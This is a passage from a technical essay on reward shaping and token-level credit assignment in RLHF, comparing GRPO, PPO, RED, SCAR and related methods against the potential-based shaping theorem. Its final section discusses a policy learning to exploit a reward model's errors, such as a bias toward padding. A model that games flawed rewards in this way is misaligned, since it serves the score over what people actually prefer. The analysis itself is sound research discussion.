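If A is the plain score, the average update over sampled responses is the gradient of the expected value of score *divided by length*. Training then optimizes for 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2, and the best reply becomes "Yes, end". With a weight of 1/M, the average update is 1/M times the gradient of the expected score, so the direction is right and only the step size changes.

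So Ielanskyi and colleagues are wrong about Dr. GRPO. They apply a condition on rewards to a formula in which σ is a weight. If the algorithm gave A/M as a reward at every token, a response would receive n · A/M in total, and longer responses would gain an unfair advantage. But their own update formula doesn't add up later credits. Equal weights in that formula must be the same for every response, but they don't have to add up to 1.

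Ielanskyi and colleagues make the same objection to BNPO, which they describe as dividing by the number of tokens in the batch. All responses in a batch share that divisor, so it too mostly changes the step size, though a long response slightly increases it. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), DAPO also weights all tokens equally across responses.

GRPO's bias depends on the group average, so it is less simple than the plain-score calculation suggests. Ignoring the standard deviation, the coefficients for the two "Yes" replies are (1.0 − average)/2 and (1.2 − average)/3. When the average is 0.3, these are 0.35 and 0.30, so the short reply gets the larger boost. When the average is above 0.6, the long reply gets the larger boost. A policy that almost always writes "Yes, end" has an average near 1.0, so the update still favours the long reply. Dividing by length therefore changes the path of training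 but not the final policy, provided the policy can give each reply any probability.

With a KL penalty, a reply's length can affect its final probability. If the program divides A by the reply's length n but does not divide the penalty, training settles where log(π/π_ref) equals A/(βn) plus a constant.

The practical complaint about GRPO is that it discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and half of a group is correct. The average and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so A is −1 for a wrong answer. Each token gets a coefficient of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. The same arithmetic favours short correct answers over long ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) infers that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. It considers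 the effect fairly small in GRPO, because good and bad samples roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces the bias to the same division and offers some experimental support. A simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same length divisor outside GRPO, in several open-source versions of Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that is standard in RLHF.

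A better argument for RREDCoT's weights is that they resemble the last row of the table. A segment's credit estimates how much the segment changed the chance of success, and an accurate estimate of that change is a valid coefficient whatever the credits add up to. But normalisation weakens the resemblance. In their main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues divide the credits by their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Credits of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 have an L1 norm of 1 but add up to only 0.6, so these weights fail the paper's own test. In a smaller experiment they use a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1 but can't represent negative credit.

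A segment's reward can also have the wrong sign. In GRPO, the advantage A is negative for a below-average response. If a wrong solution contains a segment that made the reference answer more likely, that segment's positive weight is multiplied by a negative A, so training discourages a good segment. The small experiment avoids this by measuring progress towards the model's own answer, so the largest penalties in a wrong response fall on the segments that moved it towards its mistake. RREDCoT's reported gains over GRPO, whatever their cause, don't depend on its claim of return equivalence.

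Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested a form of leave-one-out credit, which measures how much a segment raises the probability of the text after it. This credit correlated strongly with the size of the gradients, so they conclude that weighting by it would be redundant. They speculate that the same is true of attention weights.

### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes one potential for the whole of training. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change while the agent acts. Let Φₖ be the version in force at step k. The shaping term is

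γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

so the program rates each state with the version in force when the agent is there. The value that the agent receives on arriving in a state is then the same value that it gives up on leaving, and the sum telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) plus a term for the end of the episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists the conditions for that last term. In a process that never stops, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. In one that ends, a terminal potential of zero is enough, as with a fixed potential.

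The guarantee can fail if a prefix's score changes between arrival and departure. Suppose a program computes the reward for arriving at "Yes, indeed" with a prefix score of 0.9, then updates the reward model and computes the reward for leaving it with a new score of 1.2. The rewards for "Yes, indeed, end" become 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so its total falls from 0.7 to 0.4, below the 0.5 for "Yes, end".

Researchers disagree about how freely the potential can change during training under the 2012 theorem. Müller and Kudenko cite the theorem to justify retraining their potential throughout training. After each retraining, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience with the newest version. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who want a fixed potential, point out that their own length predictions depend on the policy that produced the data. They write that the standard guarantee "no longer applies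 directly" if the potential changes along with the policy.

*A Unified Framework* makes a distinction that partly resolves this. When a program recomputes rewards with a single current potential, they follow the original 1999 construction rather than the 2012 one. Each update brings a different fixed potential, so the agent faces a series of shaped problems instead of one.

For text, the series is harmless to the optimal policy. RLHF programs normally score a response after the model has finished writing it, and can use one version k of the potential from the prompt to the last token. Without discounting, and with a terminal potential of zero, the total is

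R(x, y) − Φₖ(x)

for any version k. Each version subtracts its own constant for the prompt, and every problem in the series has the same optimal policies as the original. It makes no difference whether the developer derived Φₖ from the policy, from old data or from human advice, provided that the choice of version didn't depend on the response.

So Müller and Kudenko are right about the optimal policy, at least when the recomputation covers whole episodes consistently. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues have a point about learning, because many algorithms train a second network to predict future rewards, and each new potential makes that network's predictions out of date by the difference between the old potential and the new one.

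Mixing reward-model versions within a group of responses to the same prompt is riskier. If a system updates the reward model while responses are still being written, short responses may finish before an update and long ones after it. If the update raises the prompt's prefix score from 0.5 to 0.9, "Yes, end" totals 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and "Yes, indeed, end" totals 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the response with the higher score gets the lower total. A developer can avoid this by using one version for all responses to a prompt, or by adding the prompt's prefix score back to the first token's reward so that each response's total equals its score.

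### Potentials that depend on the next action

Wiewiora and colleagues proposed potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Shaping with Φ(s, a) lowers the value of action a in state s by Φ(s, a). This amount differs between actions, so the ranking of actions can change. To restore the original ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's value whenever it chooses an action.

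The correction matters most when the advice is good. Suppose the potential equals the true optimal action values: at the start, 1.2 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", and after "Yes", 1.0 for stopping and 1.2 for "indeed". Without discounting, the shaping terms sum to minus the first token's potential. The best reply, "Yes, indeed, end", then totals 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the worst, "No, end", totals 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so an agent that skips the correction has no reason to prefer the best one.

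Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), whose method turns any reward-like advice into shaping, hoped to avoid the correction by starting the learned potential at zero, so that there would be nothing to add back. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that this doesn't work, because the amount to add back is the potential's current value, not its initial value, and the current value moves away from zero as soon as learning begins.

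The method learns Φ as a value function for the *negative* of the advice. Once it has converged, the average of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is exactly the advice. The agent therefore receives the original reward plus the raw advice, which, according to shaping theory, can change the optimal policy.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares with a discount factor of 0.3. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, and bad advice added a reward of 1 each time it moved away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping away and back forever earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, from the advice. The agent failed to learn the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

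Their alternative doesn't change the rewards. The agent learns the original action values, and the advice only biases which actions it chooses, by an amount that shrinks to zero during training. In their tests, the agent learned faster when the advice was good and still reached the optimal policy when it was bad.

### A missing guarantee doesn't prove harm

A scheme can fail all of these tests without changing which response is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in any non-trivial environment, some shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies even though no potential of the safe kind can produce them. An inferior action may gain or lose any amount, as long as it stays inferior. The paper's method therefore estimates the values of actions with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change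 which action is best. The guarantee holds for exact values, but in practice a network has to estimate them.

The new method was tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need exploration bonuses to find any. It did better than the plain bonus, which has no guarantee. Three earlier ways of making such bonuses safe did no better than the plain bonus.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions, and success rose on one task and fell on another. On a task where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without extra rewards to 97.6% with a reward function that the model had revised in response to test runs. On a task with lava to avoid, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2% with a reward function written in one attempt, though results varied widely between runs. Neither reward function had a guarantee,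 and only the success rate on the original task showed which one helped.

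## Does the guarantee say anything about the policy that training produces?

The guarantee implies little about the policy that training produces. It concerns optimal policies, while a training run stops after a fixed number of updates, usually far short of an optimal policy. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that reasoning models cannot be trained to full convergence in practice, so a method that learns faster also ends with a better model. That is a sensible reason to want token rewards, but it depends on learning speed, which the 1999 theorem does not cover.

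Results from Kang and colleagues give an idea of how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. Their reward for a conversation is 0.8 if the two recorded plans match and work, plus 0.2 if the conversation supports them, so no policy can earn more than 1. After training with PaCPO, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B passed the first check in 52.9% of test tasks and the second in 35.4%, for an average reward of 0.49, up from 0.45 before training. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.87 with no training on the task. A model as small as Qwen3-8B may be unable to match that, but a proof about the best policy can't be used to predict the reward a particular training run will reach.

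### With exact advantages, shaping changes nothing

In the three-reply example, the expected return under the sparse reward is 0.2 + 0.8p + 0.2pq, where p is the probability of "Yes" and q is the probability of "indeed" after it. The prefix-score difference lowers every total by 0.5, so the expected return becomes −0.3 + 0.8p + 0.2pq. The two formulas have the same slope everywhere, so an algorithm that always moved p and q in the direction of steepest increase would take identical steps under both rewards.

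Policy-gradient algorithms work out that slope from advantages. The table gives them for a policy that makes both choices by coin flip.

| Choice | Value, sparse reward | Value, prefix-score difference | Advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at the start | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| "No" at the start | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.45 |
| Stop after "Yes" | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| "indeed" after "Yes" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

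Li and colleagues prove the general case in their appendix. Shaping lowers every value in a state by the same potential, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another. They conclude that shaping doesn't change the direction of the policy gradient, and then that this "allows for faster convergence". The second claim doesn't follow. With exact gradients, every training step would be the same with or without shaping, so training wouldn't converge any faster. Any benefit has to come from the errors that real training makes when it estimates advantages.

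The cancellation requires a potential that is already fixed when the policy picks its next token, so it doesn't cover hindsight splits. In the earlier example of attention-based credit, the total reward remaining after "Yes" is higher for stopping than for continuing once the attention shares carry more than two thirds of the weight. An algorithm that credits each token only with its own and later rewards would then learn to stop, even with perfect estimates and unlimited time. So if a hindsight split gives a different result, training may have been converging to a different policy, not just learning at a different speed.

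### Where shaping can help

Most of the experiments on token rewards use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the *value network*, to predict the reward still to come. Write V̂(s) for its prediction at state s. Without discounting, PPO measures how far each step departs from the prediction and then adds up those errors:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

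Âₜ is the estimated advantage of the token at position t, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual remaining reward minus V̂(sₜ). This estimate gives the right gradient on average, however bad the value network is, but it is noisy. A smaller λ reduces the noise but relies more on the value network, so a bad network biases the result.

Li et al. and Kang et al. both set λ to 0.95. At that setting, the direct weight of a reward halves every 13 or 14 tokens, so a score that arrives 100 tokens later has only 0.6% of its full weight. Until the value network has learned to predict the score, early tokens in a long response get almost no credit for it.

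Suppose the value network still outputs zero everywhere, and let λ be 0.5 to make the effect visible in a short reply. After "Yes", the sparse reward gives an estimate of 1.0 for stopping and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for "indeed", so training favours the worse reply. The prefix-score difference gives 0.2 for stopping and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 for "indeed", so training favours the better one. This result depends on the prefix score after "Yes, indeed", which is 0.9. If it were below 0.8, the prefix-score difference would favour stopping too. With a perfect value network, both rewards give −0.1 for stopping and 0.1 for "indeed", whatever λ is.

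Putting the shaped reward into the formula for δ explains this. The error becomes

rₜ + [V̂(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V̂(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ)]

which is the error for the *original* reward with Φ added to the value network's output. So shaping amounts to giving the value network a first draft, which in RED consists of the reward model's prefix scores. A developer who starts the value network as a copy of the reward model supplies much the same draft without touching the rewards.

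One of the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, has no value network. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. RED subtracts the same constant from the total for every response to a prompt. The usual form of the algorithm treats the whole response as one action, so the constant cancels and RED changes nothing. Yet they report a test score of 0.253 with RED and −0.079 without it. On the training prompts, the score was lower with RED (0.298) than without it (1.264). Either their version uses the token rewards in some other way, or the difference is variation between runs.

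### Shaping as a starting guess

An older result makes the same connection for algorithms that learn action values directly. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003, dated 2011 in some later papers), Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents. Each keeps a table of estimated action values and, after each step, moves one entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted best value in the next state. The first agent receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀, while the second receives none and starts from Q₀ + Φ.

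Let Δ be the change in each entry so far. Both agents then compute the same error:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The first agent gets the two Φ terms from the shaping reward, and the second gets them from its own table. The changes start out equal at zero, and if they are equal before an update, they are equal after it. For example, suppose Q₀ is zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and both agents stop after "Yes". The first agent's reward of 0.2 moves its entry from 0 to 0.1, and the second agent's reward of 1.0 moves its entry from 0.8 to 0.9.

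Wiewiora's second theorem is that the two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. The usual rules meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally taking a random one instead. For such an agent, shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial action values. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which an agent whose initial values are too low may need exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time, while optimistic values keep that time polynomial in a deterministic environment.

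The equivalence only partly carries over to language models. Wiewiora proves it for value estimates stored in a table and leaves open whether it holds in continuous state spaces. In a neural network, an update for one text also changes the outputs for others, so the equivalence holds only if Φ remains a fixed term added to the network's output, as in the formula for δ. A policy-gradient learner also picks its tokens from the policy, not from value estimates, so changing the initial values doesn't affect the first responses it writes, only the estimated advantages of their tokens. Shaping can't lead the policy to a token that it never samples, however high the potential of the next state.

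Müller and Kudenko (2025) measured how much the match between the potential and the agent's starting values can matter. Even with the true optimal values as the potential, which ought to be ideal guidance, the agent didn't converge within 100,000 steps on a 25-by-25 grid when its initial action values were all −1 or all 1. It converged quickly when they were 0. With this potential, the best action in each state earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. An agent that starts from 1 finds every action worse than its estimate and has to keep trying them all. One that starts from −1 may try a mediocre action, find it better than its estimate, and repeat it.

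Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant everywhere except at the end of an episode. Within each task, the optimal policy is the same with any such shift or with no shaping, but the agents' performance differed. On Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, only the unshifted potential and one shifted version solved the task reliably. On Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, every shift that lowered the potential left performance close to zero, while agents with an unshifted or raised potential learned faster than an agent without shaping.

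In text generation without discounting (γ = 1), adding a constant c to the potential of every unfinished state lowers the end token's reward by c and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Until the value network has learned to expect this lower reward, the change can affect when the model stops writing. Müller and Kudenko tested only Q-learning and its neural-network version on small tasks, so the size of the effects they found can't be used to estimate the size in RLHF. They also describe a problem that doesn't occur at γ = 1. With discounting, a small rise in a positive potential can produce a negative shaping reward. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the potential rises from 0.9 to 0.905, the shaping reward is about −0.004.

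### What the training runs found

The table gives average scores on test prompts from PPO runs. Each study uses its own reward models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and task | Model under training | Sparse reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Nectar questions | LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | Attention −0.428; RED 3.475 |
| The same | LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | Attention 2.482; RED 5.625 |
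| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | RED 4.504 |
| Cao and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | Even split 7.73; SCAR 9.27 |
| The same, Reddit summaries | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | Even split 1.68; SCAR 4.35 |
| The same, following instructions | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | Even split 6.17; SCAR 7.31 |
| Koo and colleagues, helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA-7B | 5.94 | Attention 6.24; SHAP 5.91; LIME 5.86 |
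| The same, UltraFeedback prompts | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 4.35 | Attention 4.42; SHAP 4.46; LIME 4.46 |

In the first row, the model scored −1.845 before reinforcement learning. The three rewards share an optimal policy, and with a KL penalty that policy is unique. If all three runs had reached it, their average scores would be the same apart from sampling error, but the best and worst differ by 3.9 points. Under the reward model's formula, a gap of that size on every prompt means the best run's response would be preferred 98% of the time. At most one run can have reached the shared optimum, and quite possibly none did. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover runs that stop before reaching the optimum.

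RED dates from 2024, when LLaMA-7B was already an old model, and the largest model in the table has eight billion parameters. The results are useful evidence that the form of the reward matters, but they are no basis for expecting the same margins from a current frontier model. Even within the table, RED's lead over the sparse reward on Nectar varies from 2.0 points to 0.35 depending on the base model.

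The studies disagree about which splits help. Li and colleagues found that attention-based credit did worse than the sparse reward in both of their PPO comparisons on Nectar, and they suggest that attention weights fail to capture what the reward model responds to. Koo and colleagues found that attention-based credit did better than the sparse reward on both of their tasks. Results for the even split also conflict. Cao and colleagues found that it did better than the sparse reward on film reviews and worse on instruction following, whereas Chan and colleagues had found it worse on film reviews and better on single-turn dialogue. Cao and colleagues built on Chan and colleagues' code for those two tasks.

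Some of this must be variation between runs, which few of the studies measured. Li and colleagues' table has no error bars. Cao and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, and on film reviews their scores had a spread of 0.86 with the sparse reward and 0.02 with the even split. SCAR's lead of 2.4 points there is too large for that spread to explain. However, several of the other spreads are 0.00, which is surprisingly small for separate training runs.

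In the RED paper's noise test, training on noisy token rewards still beat training on the sparse reward, and Li and colleagues infer from this that even a poor redistribution can work. But random noise favours no token over another, so it makes each estimate less precise and averages out over many samples. Attention credit also keeps the totals fixed, yet in the same paper it did worse than the sparse reward. The test shows that training can tolerate imprecise credit, but it may not tolerate credit that is wrong in a consistent direction.

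A second test changed only the constant. RED leaves the prompt's prefix score out of the total, which Li and colleagues describe as a useful form of optimistic or pessimistic initialisation. When they added it back, spread evenly over the tokens, the test score fell from 3.475 to 2.772, which they take as support for their view. On the training prompts, though, the two versions scored 3.345 and 3.339. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether leaving the prefix score out helped or the difference on the test set was due to chance.

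A valid split can also produce a policy that scores lower on the training objective, as results with separate scores for helpfulness and harm show. The training reward was half the difference between the two scores. With PPO and LLaMA, RED raised this reward on test prompts from 0.50 to 0.65. With the leave-one-out algorithm, RED lowered it from 0.24 to 0.11, while the model before reinforcement learning had scored 0.28. That RED run improved on helpfulness but worsened by more on harm.

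Koo and colleagues write that explanation methods alone should not bring significant improvements, because shaping may make learning easier but doesn't guarantee finding better local optima. In their runs, SHAP and LIME scored slightly below the sparse reward on helpful dialogue. Both greatly reduced the value network's prediction error, which fits the idea that any benefit comes through estimation. The lower error doesn't prove this, because splitting the score also gives the network less to predict. Halfway through an evenly split response, for example, only half the score remains.

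Searching for weights on the explanation scores did better, with a best result of 6.58 on helpful dialogue. The search keeps the weights that score highest on validation prompts and involves extra training, so some of the gain may come from that selection and training. A search over all three sources of credit reached only 5.74, below the result for the sparse reward, even though it could have matched the simpler combinations by setting a weight to zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of trials.

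The two 2026 methods show smaller differences, on tasks that a program or a judge can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
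| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests, but it weights the gradient instead of assigning rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The comparison is also confounded, because RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation and the two runs seem to have used different rewards, with a verifier's verdict for GRPO and the probability of the reference answer for RREDCoT.

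PaCPO, published in October 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because Kang and colleagues trained it and plain PPO on the same terminal reward and the same number of conversations. PaCPO passed both checks in 28.3% of the 240 test tasks, PPO in 25.0% and GRPO in 26.3%. PaCPO's lead over PPO is eight tasks. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would fairly often produce a difference of about four percentage points, and there was only one training seed. Kang and colleagues also shuffled the credits among the turns of each conversation, which leaves the total, and therefore the optimum, unchanged. Success fell to 26.3%, or five tasks fewer. A drop is what one would expect if the timing of credit matters, but a difference of five tasks is too small to establish that it does.

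### A flawed reward model keeps its flaws

Suppose people prefer "Yes, end", but the reward model scores "Yes, indeed, end" higher only because it is biased toward padding. Every split that satisfies the guarantee keeps "Yes, indeed, end" as the best reply, because the guarantee preserves the reward model's ranking, including its mistakes. A split that speeds up learning therefore makes the policy learn those mistakes sooner.

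The reward model that Cao and colleagues used for summaries matched human preferences in about 74% of held-out comparisons. It scored SCAR's summaries 2.75 points higher on average than those from the policy trained on the sparse reward. If that gap held for every prompt, the reward model would predict that people prefer SCAR's summary 94% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, preferred it 61.2% of the time. On instruction following, the gap was only 0.38 points, which predicts a 59% preference for SCAR under the same assumption, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's response 56.3% of the time. We would expect this pattern if training on summaries had partly exploited the reward model's errors, although a language model is also an imperfect substitute for human judges.

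Policies with nearly the same score can also differ in quality. In Koo and colleagues' runs on helpful dialogue, the policy trained with the sparse reward scored 5.94 and the one trained with SHAP scored 5.91. Against the starting model, the sparse policy won 48.7% of comparisons on a public benchmark and the SHAP policy won 54.0%. Koo and colleagues suspect that the sparse run overfitted the reward model. The sparse policy won 56% on the benchmark's helpfulness questions alone, so its lower overall win rate may be partly due to prompts unlike those it trained on.

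Li and colleagues found similar mismatches on Reddit summaries with LLaMA. A model trained by direct preference optimization had a reward-model score of −0.055, slightly below the −0.051 of the model before preference training, yet GPT-4 preferred its summaries to that model's 64.5% of the time. RED scored 0.222 and won 65.5% of the time. Only RED clearly improved the reward-model score, but the two methods' win rates were just one percentage point apart.

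In one of their showcase examples, asked who was the first king of Belgium, the model trained with the sparse reward replied that Belgium has no king. The model trained with RED correctly named Leopold I, but it wrongly said that he led the Allied forces in the 1815 campaign against Napoleon and gave the wrong month for his death. If the reward model doesn't lower its score for such errors, a split that preserves the total won't lower the answer's overall reward either.
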